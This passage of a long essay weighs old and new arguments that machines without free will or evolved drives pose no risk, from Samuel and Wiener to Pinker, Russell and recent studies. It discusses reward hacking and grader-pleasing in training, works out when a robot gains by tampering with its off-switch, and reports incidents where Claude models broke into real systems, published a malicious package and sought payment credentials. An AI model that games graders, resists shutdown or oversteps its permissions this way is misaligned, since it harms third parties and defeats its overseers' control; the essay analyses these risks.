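Samuel had already described several small cases of the same problem in his 1959 paper. In one, he set the sign of the piece-advantage feature himself because it defined the task. If the sign were reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at losing its pieces. Nothing in the learning procedure could detect that the sign was wrong.

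Another case arose when Samuel had the program memorise positions and their scores. Two kings can beat one from almost anywhere on the board. Once the program had learned this, every available move led to a position scored as a win, so the scores did not favour the move that would finish the game. Several early attempts at learning failed for this reason. Samuel fixed this by slightly reducing a position's score for every extra move needed to reach it, which made a quick win worth more than a slow one.

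Samuel's learning procedure tried to make the score of a position agree with the score that the machine would calculate later. He noted in a footnote that a formula could achieve perfect agreement by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but would be useless for playing checkers. He prevented this by forcing the piece-advantage feature into every formula.

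Sixty years later, an accident at OpenAI closely matched Samuel's example of the reversed sign. Researchers there were training a language model to produce text that people would rate highly, and a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. Because the bug also reversed a second term, the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem when it was over (Ziegler et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

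A defender of Samuel can say that people made all these mistakes, and Samuel himself argued roughly this. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) found a 1952 paper by Wiener level-headed. Wiener had written there that the dangers of machines were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel contrasted this with what he called Wiener's later, "almost paranoid" obsession with automation, and judged that the fears had turned out largely unjustified.

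This was a reasonable verdict on the years from 1960 to 1981. Computers had done a great deal of good, and none had started a war. But the missile machine of 1960 also embodies human stupidity, so Samuel was accepting Wiener's description of the danger while denying the danger. Knowing who made the mistake helps us assign blame and prevent the next one, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the people the missiles hit. Wiener never denied that people were at fault. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" about what we can and cannot leave to machines.

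Samuel had better grounds to resist another of Wiener's arguments, which compared machines to slaves. Wiener wrote that we want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. Many clever Greek slaves, he wrote, must have dominated their Roman masters. This argument implies that capable machines will stop obeying, but it relies on an analogy with people, who have purposes of their own before anyone enslaves them. Wiener's missile machine example doesn't depend on that analogy, because the machine never disobeys.

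### Whether the instructor must be cleverer

By 1964 Samuel's checkers program was beating him consistently, but he maintained that this posed no threat to human superiority. Burck (1964) quotes him in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* as saying that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to require "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding" than the machine will have. Samuel expected that machines would one day program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But he thought they could do so only after people had shown them how, which would require people to have still greater understanding.

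He said the machine beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He predicted that a champion chess program would win the same way, and Deep Blue did. But it is hard to see why this should reassure anyone, because if one side in a conflict can do years of analysis in seconds, the other side will probably lose, however imaginative it is.

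The explanation is also incomplete, because speed accounts for how the program searched but doesn't show that Samuel already had the knowledge in its weights. He admitted that he had been unable to define some of the concepts that checkers experts use, and that apparently nobody understood the game well enough to draw up an ideal list of features.

The phrase "or at least of understanding" makes the claim more plausible. Samuel understood how to build a machine that learns checkers, and his program did not. But understanding how to teach a skill is different from having the skill. Chess coaches regularly lose to their best pupils, the programmers of AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol, and the people who trained Claude did not know the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with its help in November 2026. Natural selection is an even clearer counterexample, because it produced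 human intelligence without understanding anything.

Even if instructing a machine took more intelligence than the machine ends up with, the instructor might not stay in control. For example, a programmer far cleverer than the give-away checkers program could still reverse a sign by mistake.

### Systems that nobody wrote

In his 1959 paper, Samuel distinguished two ways to make a machine learn. The first, which he chose, was to design a program for one task. The second was to take a randomly connected network and shape its behaviour with "a reward-and-punishment routine". He thought the second approach should eventually lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical devices were a long way off because the networks of the time were so much smaller than the nervous systems of animals.

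In 1964 he acknowledged that this approach might be an exception to his argument. People might build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He guessed that the chance was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that such a machine would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection. (The arithmetic is wrong. Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which at those prices comes to about $10 billion.)

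Today's leading systems descend from the approach that Samuel set aside, though nobody had to copy the brain's wiring to build them. A language model starts with random weights and learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug, and a person, another model or a program that runs tests scores the attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats many times.

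Halpern's description of the computer as a store of our thoughts fits a payroll program, because its programmers worked out what should happen to each employee's tax and wrote it down. The description doesn't fit a language model, because although developers wrote the training procedure, nobody had the thoughts that the model's billions of weights are supposed to store.

Training also weakens Samuel's claim about intentions. He wrote a fixed objective into the checkers program's code, where he could find and change it. A trained language model has no line of code that states its objective. Its developers choose what to reward, and training strengthens whatever tendencies happen to earn the reward, which may not be the ones the developers intended.

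Suppose a model has to fix a fault in a program, and a grader runs ten tests on the result. The model can earn full marks by fixing the fault or by writing code that recognises the ten tests and returns the expected answers. Both attempts get the same score, so training strengthens both equally. If the model acquires a habit of looking for whatever the grader will accept, the developers have rewarded that habit without asking for it.

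### Pleasing the grader

This habit is difficult to detect. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what the developers want.

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often than earlier ones.

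All the versions came from one run, and the later ones differed from the earlier ones in having had more of the same training, so the training is the likely cause of the shift. The study is weaker evidence of how often a finished product would behave this way, because companies normally add safety training before releasing a model, and the researchers had to create the conflict artificially to measure the response.

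Samuel might have said that o3's developers told it to satisfy the grader, since they rewarded it for doing so. "Told" would then again mean only that their procedure produced the result. The model increasingly did what the grader rewarded when it believed that its developers wanted something else.

On 3 December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

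Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. If a model trains for 1,000 rounds in a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn a reward up to 1,000 times. If the developers spread the same rounds evenly over 100 environments, each local trick can earn a reward at most 10 times, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn one in all 1,000 rounds.

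This is a prediction about what training favours, not a measurement of how common reward-seeking is in any released model. The same arithmetic favours the habit of doing what the user asked, which works in every environment where the grader marks correctly. The two habits earn different rewards only where the grader makes a mistake, so developers who want models that do what the user asked have a strong reason to find out how often their graders are wrong.

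## Machines without free will

In his 1960 reply to Wiener, Samuel also argued that a machine "does not possess a will". Used to dismiss risk, the argument is that only something with a will of its own can turn against its makers, so a machine, which has none, cannot. In 1964, Burck reported that Samuel still scoffed at the idea of a future machine having "a will, properly defined, of its own".

Peter Levine of Tufts University gave a newer version of the argument after reading Searle's review of Bostrom. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine wrote that computers are no more likely to rise up than tables and chairs, "because they won't want anything".

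### Samuel's dilemma

Samuel supported his claim with a dilemma, which Today in Science History reproduces. He wrote that anyone who thinks a machine can do more than its programmer has provided for must believe either in magic or that "the existence of man's will is an illusion" and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's. The dilemma works only on readers who reject both options.

Newell and Simon, two of Samuel's colleagues in AI research, came close to accepting his second option, that people are mechanical and their will is an illusion. They argued in the same 1964 article that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program us at birth and the rest depends on how we absorb what life gives us. Simon said that "a complex but finite and determinate set of laws" could account for the "free behavior" of a reasonably intelligent person. He accepted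 that people are mechanical but did not call their will an illusion.

Philosophers call this position compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a survey in which almost 60 percent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. He gives the example of a judge who treats a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. Both acts have physical causes, but the judge wants to know whether the act came from the person's own beliefs and aims, and the answer doesn't depend on whether physics is deterministic. Samuel left out the possibility that a compatibilist can therefore defend, that people are mechanical and their will is real, with no magic involved.

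Compatibilism may be wrong, and some scientists think free will is an illusion. They often cite an experiment from the early 1980s, in which Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and note the time on a clock when they first felt the urge. Electrical activity in the brain began building up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it. Yuan's *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* describes two later findings that weaken the usual interpretation. Aaron Schurger noticed that the build-up looked like random background activity drifting across a threshold. When Uri Maoz had people decide which of two charities would receive a real $1,000, the build-up disappeared.

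If sceptics are right that nobody has ever had free will, then people without it have fought every war in history. Lacking free will would therefore not make a machine safe.

### Turing on free will

Turing had discussed the same problem on the BBC in 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, yet the program completely determines what a digital computer does. He suggested two ways to reconcile these claims. Our feeling of free will may be an illusion, or we may really have free will although nothing in our behaviour shows it. In the second case, even a machine that imitated a person perfectly would be "a mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could ever decide between the two.

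We can judge this dismissal without deciding whether free will exists. If free will is an illusion, people are dangerous without it. If it is real but never shows in behaviour, a machine without it may behave exactly like a person who has it, and its attacks would do just as much damage.

On either view, Turing said, a machine that imitates a brain must appear to have free will. Its designers could make its behaviour depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, whose atoms decay at unpredictable times. But he thought this unnecessary, because it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. For example, a machine could start with 7 and, at each step, multiply by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. It would produce 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. The rule determines every number, but few people who saw only the list would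 guess the next one.

Randomness makes a machine harder to predict but doesn't give it a will in any sense that matters here. If a decaying atom made your arm jerk, you would have less control over your arm. Turing said that a random element did not solve the main problem, which was how to program a machine to think.

### Three meanings of "will"

The word "will" can mean at least three things. One is the power to make choices that nothing has caused. Another is independence from anyone else's control, which a prisoner loses and a free citizen has. The third is the steady pursuit of a goal, as when we speak of an athlete's will to win. An ordinary chess program with no random element has only the third:

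| Meaning of "will" | Does the chess program have it? |
|---|---|
| Uncaused choice | No. From the same position, with the same settings, it plays the same move |
| Independence from control | No. Its owner can stop it or change how it scores positions |
| Steady pursuit of a goal | Yes. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another |

We can test for the third kind of will by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes in a way that still leads to the same result. A ball rolling into a valley fails this test, because it stops if we build a wall across its path. A table fails too, so Levine's comparison overlooks an important difference between furniture and computers. He adds that computers would not object if we rewrote their instructions to keep ourselves in charge. That may be true, but a chess program plays to keep its queen even though it doesn't object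 to losing it.

The harm claim requires a machine to have an objective that differs from what people want and enough ability to get around obstacles, which may include people. It doesn't require the machine to make uncaused choices. Wiener's missile machine starts a war because the scoring rules favour war, and every step has a cause.

The machine doesn't have to start out independent either. The officers in charge of the missile machine can switch it off at any time before the launch, but they don't see the need to, and so the harm occurs. A machine could dominate people permanently only if they lost control of it at some point, but it might gain its independence by pursuing its goal. A chess program starts the game without control of the centre of the board and takes it because that helps it win.

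Chess programs show that a machine with no will in either of the first two senses can defeat a person who is trying to stop it. These programs aren't dangerous, because they can only make chess moves.

### Wiener's change of mind

In the early 1950s Wiener himself offered the reassurance that Samuel later gave. He wrote in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were not those of "an independent will". In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), he discussed a governing machine imagined by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle. The machine would collect facts about markets, production and public opinion, predict what people were likely to do, and so let the state beat every other player in the game of politics. Wiener did not expect it to take control of humanity by itself, because he considered it "far too crude and imperfect" to show a thousandth of a human being's "purposive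 independent behavior". He feared the people who might use it to control everyone else.

Wiener's reason was that the machines were crude, so it could stop applying as they improved. He seems to have known this, since he described their main weakness as one that "saves us so far". The same book contains an early form of his later view. He distinguished a constraint, which permanently fixes some part of a machine's behaviour, from a preference, which makes one kind of behaviour more likely but allows others. He warned that a chess machine that learns may turn without notice into a machine that does something else entirely if its designers do not build in the rules as constraints. He also wrote that a learning machine would be "in no way" obliged to decide as we would have decided.

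By 1960 Wiener thought learning machines could be dangerous in their own right, though he never claimed they had acquired a will. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in 1964 whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he answered, "If we let them." They would not do so, he added, "unless we create a setup by which they will". If people turned out to be less clever than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide and not assassination. He had stopped treating machines' lack of an independent will as a reassurance because he no longer thought a machine needed one to do great harm.

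In his 1981 comments, Samuel treated this as a change for the worse and called the later fears "largely unjustified". He attributed Wiener's calm in 1952 to a belief that computers would always be severely limited, because they were much less complex than the brain and far bulkier for what they could do. Samuel pointed out that Wiener had not foreseen later progress, which was about to put a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square. By Samuel's own account, Wiener's original reason for calm had largely disappeared.

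### Free will in language-model agents

Some philosophers now argue that certain machines do have free will, in a modest sense. List sets three conditions for free will. The system must act towards goals based on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must control what it does. He illustrates control with the example of raising his arm to vote. He would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and he would raise it again with the same intention in similar circumstances.

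List argues that even a deterministic machine could meet the condition about alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. "She is thirsty and there is tea and coffee" fits a vast number of exact brain states, some of which lead to tea and others to coffee. Each exact state may have only one outcome, but the description of the person leaves both open. One might object that "someone threw the die" leaves six outcomes open, and dice have no free will. List can reply that we often need to treat people as agents to explain what they do, but don't need to treat a die as one to explain how it lands.

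By this standard, List denies free will to a chess computer, because we could describe it as a rule that assigns a move to each position, without mentioning choices or goals. But chess has far too many positions for anyone to write that rule out in full. The short way to state it is to say that the machine picks the move that scores best, and that description includes a goal, as List partly concedes in a footnote. If he is nevertheless right, Deep Blue had no free will when it beat Kasparov, so even a philosopher who thinks machines can have free will does not think they need it to win.

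In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University, applied List's conditions to language models equipped with memory and planning. He discusses two cases, Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He argues that the only workable way to explain what either does is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this "functional" free will, and does not claim that the agents are conscious or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect. List dislikes the label because it suggests a lesser kind of free will, and he thinks there is only one kind.

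In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models lack free will even by compatibilist standards. A model usually picks its next token partly at random, which he says is not choosing because the model neither weighs reasons nor commits itself to the result. It may write that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking them in another conversation, with no sense that it must reconcile the two. He compares its outputs to a thermometer reading of 22°C, which represents the temperature only to the people who read it.

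Keshet is right that picking tokens at random doesn't amount to choice, but his description of training is out of date. He writes that developers use sampling only after training. That is true when a model learns to predict text, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from attempts it has sampled itself. A model trained this way can come to pursue goals fairly steadily. Pursuing goals doesn't show that the model takes responsibility for anything, which is what Keshet mainly denies.

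*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, a 2026 manuscript, raises a different objection, which goes back to Descartes. What people say suits their situation, but nothing in the situation seems to force them to say it. A rain cloud may prompt someone to mention an umbrella, a childhood holiday or nothing at all. According to the manuscript, language models always depend on identifiable inputs, so they are impelled to act rather than inclined to. This contrast is clearest for a chatbot that answers one question. An agent that works for hours from a single instruction responds largely to its own earlier notes, and it may be nearly as hard to say what prompted a given step as it is with a person.

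Neither objection gives much reason to think such machines are less dangerous. The manuscript's own example of a device whose inputs explain its behaviour is a "smart" missile that changes course to follow its target. Even if Keshet is right that Martela's drone made no choice and committed itself to nothing, the drone still killed its victim.

### Who answers for the harm

Free will matters more when we ask whom to blame. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an announcement of Martela's paper, suggests moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. Martela himself says only that free will is necessary for responsibility, not that it is enough. List agrees, and thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack the moral understanding responsibility requires. Keshet holds that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that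 design, deploy and use the systems. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms, and that we can test whether it does.

The answer could affect who is liable when an agent causes harm. Suppose an agent wipes a hospital's records. If its developer could escape liability by saying the agent chose freely, the hospital would have to seek compensation from a program that owns nothing, and the developer would have less reason to test the next version. But blaming the agent need not excuse the developer. List compares AI systems to corporations, which he also counts as agents with free will, and a court that fines a corporation can still convict one of its directors.

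Wiener wrote in 1954 that armies and corporations that use people as cogs are machines too. He warned that someone who leaves a decision to such an organization or to a literal machine casts "his responsibility to the winds" and will find it coming back "seated on the whirlwind".

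## Machines without evolved drives

A machine can pursue a harmful goal without consciousness or free will, so the lack of either does not rule out the risk. Some critics make a stronger argument. They accept that machines may have goals but see no source for harmful ones. They argue that greed, fear and the wish to dominate come from evolution, and that because machines did not evolve, even a very intelligent one would have no interest in ruling us.

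Several well-known scientists argued this way within about a year of one another. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. That November Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, called such warnings a "silly way of expressing anxiety", and the website Edge invited other scientists to respond. In January 2015 nearly 200 people wrote essays for Edge on machines that think.

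### Five versions

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and held that the goals come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. Pinker thought that stories of robots deposing their masters project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that many people who predict disaster never consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but not wanting to dominate anyone.

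Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, made a similar case in *Les Enjeux de la Recherche en Intelligence Artificielle*, a text for the Collège de France in Paris. He wrote that evolution gave people instincts that helped the species survive, so we can turn violent when threatened and we want resources to avoid starving. Intelligent machines, he argued, would have such instincts only if their designers deliberately built them in. But he thought machines would eventually have feelings, fears and moral values, some programmed and some learned, and that people would then have to work out how to align those values with human ones. He placed that task a few decades away, so his reassurance depends partly on timing.

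The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told readers to relax. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he argued that a malevolent machine would need both an intention to do something and an understanding of human goals and behaviour. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, gives a machine no "wants". He thought the Roomba was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world at the time. It finds its way around furniture, and when it hears dirt in its suction system it circles the spot until the noise dies down. Yet it doesn't know that people exist, and treats a person like any other obstacle. (Brooks also expected the missing abilities to take centuries, which is a separate argument.)

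Roger Schank, whose story-reading programs had been Searle's original target, wrote in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), "We have all been watching too many movies." He expected people to use the first intelligent walking machine as a household servant. Human servants can be annoying because they have human needs, he argued, but "Computers don't have such needs." He saw no reason for anyone to build a robot that could form a union with other robots.

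The writer S. Abbas Raza made the most sweeping claim in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), arguing that only a fully Darwinian process can give a creature purposes of its own. If engineers assembled an AI from separate programs, he wrote, they would choose its values and could easily prevent it from changing the basic ones. If they instead copied the structure of the brain, including its emotional centres, the machine's survival needs would still differ so much from an animal's that it could develop desires of its own only through a long history of reproduction, variation and selection. Raza concluded that because it won't have that history, we will end up giving it "whatever values we choose for it".

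These versions share a line of reasoning:

1. Greed, fear and the wish to dominate come from natural selection.
2. Machines do not come from natural selection.
3. So machines will not have these drives unless someone builds them in.
4. A machine without these drives has no reason to seek power or resist its makers.
5. So we need not fear that machines will do either.

### Intelligence and motives

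Lines 1 and 2 are close enough to the truth, and Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is sound. He found it comforting because it means intelligence alone will not turn a machine into a tyrant. Bostrom's case for worrying depends on the same distinction, since it also means intelligence alone will not make a machine care about people.

Pinker's criticism did apply to some people. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes the computer designer Danny Hillis, who predicted that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power" like us. It also quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who agreed with Pinker and called intelligence a toolbox for reaching a given goal. Bach expected artificial minds to start with the motives of the organisations that use them. That is only partly reassuring, since some organisations want to win wars or drive out their competitors,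 and their machines could acquire those aims without evolving.

Brooks and Schank were right that films mislead. Brooks mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, and wrote that in all of them a computer decides that people can't be trusted and starts killing them. Viewers learn to look for resentment or pride in the machine, and can reasonably stop worrying when they find none. MIRI observes that Brooks seemed to have this kind of story in mind, whereas Bostrom was concerned with a machine that simply gets better at planning. But *2001* is closer to Bostrom's concern than Brooks allowed. Its computer, HAL, turns on the crew after discovering that they plan to disconnect it, and explains that the mission is too important for it to let them.

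Whatever the film suggests about HAL's feelings, the reason HAL gives for resisting mentions only its task. If a machine can have such a reason, line 4 is false.

### Goals that serve other goals

In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro asked what harm could come from a robot built only to play chess. He answered that, without careful design, a sufficiently advanced one would resist being turned off, try to acquire resources and make copies of itself. By "drives" he meant tendencies, not urges, that such a system will have unless its designers counteract them, because they help with almost any goal.

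Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. His list of instrumental goals also includes keeping one's present goals and improving one's intelligence and technology. A machine whose only aim is to deliver parcels on time, for example, has a reason to keep that aim, because it can predict that fewer parcels will arrive on time if someone changes its aim to saving fuel.

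Ordinary software already seeks resources in a harmless way. On a long journey, the navigation program in an electric car plans a stop at a charging station. The program has no hunger and the driver asked only to reach Edinburgh, but the car can't get there without recharging.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, used this reasoning to answer Brooks and others in the Edge discussion. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) writes that the main worry is the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a note from a Cambridge research centre, quotes him as saying that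 there is "no need for a proof, just a convincing argument" for a more than infinitesimal possibility. That is the right standard for answering the claim that there is nothing to worry about, but showing that the danger is large requires more.

### Dinner at eight

The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel, in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), wrote that computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". Suppose this is true of Schank's household robot, whose sole objective is to have dinner on the table at eight. If nobody interferes, it has a 99 percent chance of succeeding. There is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes.

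If the robot accepts this risk, it stays on with probability 0.8, and the chance of dinner is

0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792,

or about 79 percent. If it first makes sure that nobody can reach the switch, the chance is 99 percent. A robot that picks whichever plan is more likely to produce dinner will protect the switch. It doesn't have to fear anything, or mind being off at any other time of day.

More generally, if p is the chance of success when nobody interferes and s is the chance of a stop, preventing the stop raises the robot's chance of success by s × p. The formula doesn't depend on the task, so a robot that files tax returns or looks for a cure for malaria has the same incentive as one that cooks. The incentive can be small. If the chance of a stop is one in a thousand, the robot gains about a tenth of a percentage point, and almost any drawback of protecting the switch would outweigh that.

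An attempt to prevent the stop may also fail. Suppose that the owners always switch the robot off if they catch it tampering:

| What the robot does | Chance of dinner |
|---|---|
| Accepts the risk of a stop | 79.2% |
| Tampers, and escapes notice half the time | 49.5% |
| Tampers, and escapes notice nine times in ten | 89.1% |
| Tampers, and always escapes notice | 99.0% |

Tampering with the switch serves the robot's objective only if it works more than 80 percent of the time. A robot too clumsy to succeed that often will leave the switch alone, even if it has exactly the same objective as a skilful robot that would tamper. Owners could therefore watch clumsy robots behave well for years and learn little about what a skilful one will do.

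The result changes if the objective penalizes tampering with the switch. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for dinner and loses 0.3 for tampering. If tampering is certain to work, the robot expects 0.99 − 0.3 = 0.69 points from tampering and 0.792 from leaving the switch alone, so it leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.198 has this effect. But the designers have to think of including the penalty, and they have to define tampering broadly enough to cover actions such as talking the owners out of switching the robot off.

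Russell later accused LeCun of repeating the claim that machines would have no reason to have a self-preservation instinct. Russell's favourite counterexample was a robot told to fetch the coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. In a reply that Parlons Futur reproduces, LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people would be clever enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

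LeCun may be right about what engineers will do, but this defence differs from his earlier argument that a machine would have no survival instinct unless someone built one in. He now relied on engineers to choose good objectives and add safeguards, precautions that would be unnecessary if a machine without evolved drives never had a reason to resist. He nevertheless repeated the earlier argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019). According to its subtitle, AI "never needed to evolve" and so did not develop the survival instinct that leads to domination.

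### What the objective leaves out

Russell made a second argument in his 2014 comment, which doesn't involve self-preservation. If a system can affect n features of the world but its objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

For example, a machine might divide 100 units of water between a farm and a river. If the farm gets x units, the harvest is √x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the machine's objective is to maximize the harvest, it gives the farm all 100 units and leaves the river dry, because even the last unit raises the harvest by half a percent, from 9.95 to 10. If the designers value the river by the same formula and add √(100 − x) to the objective, the machine splits the water equally.

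The river dries up because leaving water in it would mean less for the farm, and the objective gives the river no value. This requires no hostility toward the river. If the river and the farm didn't compete for water, the machine would have no reason to drain the river, which is why Russell wrote "often" and not "always".

Four years later, Pinker took up this kind of case in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). In one example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands what people meant. He argued that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence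 itself, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

Pinker's point about testing concerns the engineers. His point about understanding is partly right, because language models have turned out to be good at working out what people mean, and they now seem unlike a genie that takes every wish literally. But it conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and goals. He had said that goals come from somewhere other than intelligence, so a machine could understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con man understands his victim's wishes without sharing them. Similarly, an intelligent machine will balance the goals it has, but the safety of the town will affect its choice only if it is one of those goals.

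### Breeding for obedience

A more serious objection to Omohundro and Russell is that real systems are not pure maximisers. The dinner calculation describes a robot that compares plans only by their chance of success. A Roomba would clean more floor if nobody ever switched it off, but it doesn't guard its switch, because its program doesn't represent the possibility of being switched off. The incentive to prevent shutdown affects only a system that can foresee the shutdown, compare plans by their results and act to prevent it. Agents built on language models can do all this to some extent, but much of their behaviour consists of habits acquired in training, and they may stop when asked out of habit even when a different plan would score better.

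Training can also shape the goals themselves. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between AI systems would favour selfish ones. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, replies that people decide which systems to keep, and can select for "docility, obedience and non-aggression", much as breeders did with dogs. It does agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. In the Edge collection, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich likewise identified reproduction with autonomy as the dangerous step towards an intelligence explosion, though he thought engineers could easily limit the resources that new systems receive.

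This argument is better than the original because it gives a reason to expect good motives, whereas Pinker and LeCun gave only a reason not to expect evolved ones. But it requires people to select well. Dog breeders see how a dog behaves all day, while a training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score, which sometimes includes a habit of pleasing the grader. Training is also a selection process, as van der Weij and colleagues treat it in their framework, so the fact that AI never had to evolve matters less than LeCun supposed.

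Raza's assurance that we will choose the machines' values has also become harder to accept. He imagined engineers programming the values in. But language models learn to predict text full of human ambition, jealousy and fear of death, and they can pick up these patterns without having evolved.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2019 Pinker wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". None has taken over a lab since, but in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target machine. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

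In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number that cost money. To pay for the number, it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

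The model looked for money because it needed a phone number, which is a clear example of an instrumental goal. Nobody had given it a drive to acquire money, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models recklessly kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, and because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Researchers reran the model from points in the record with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Pinker's reply about stupid blunders doesn't fit this case well, since the model could recognise the possible harm and still go ahead.

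Other models behaved more like the trained and imperfect maximisers that critics of Omohundro describe. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the exercise allowed this. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. In a simulation of its own case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement. If they do, that would support the view that people can breed machines for better conduct.

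The incidents are weaker evidence about machines that seek power. The models had been told to carry out a cyberattack, so their hostile behaviour did not arise from a harmless task like making dinner. None tried to prevent a shutdown or worked with other agents, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. However, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The models also ran without the safeguards used in released products, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is assessing its own models, but it has arranged for METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate independently.

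### A model that considers its own training

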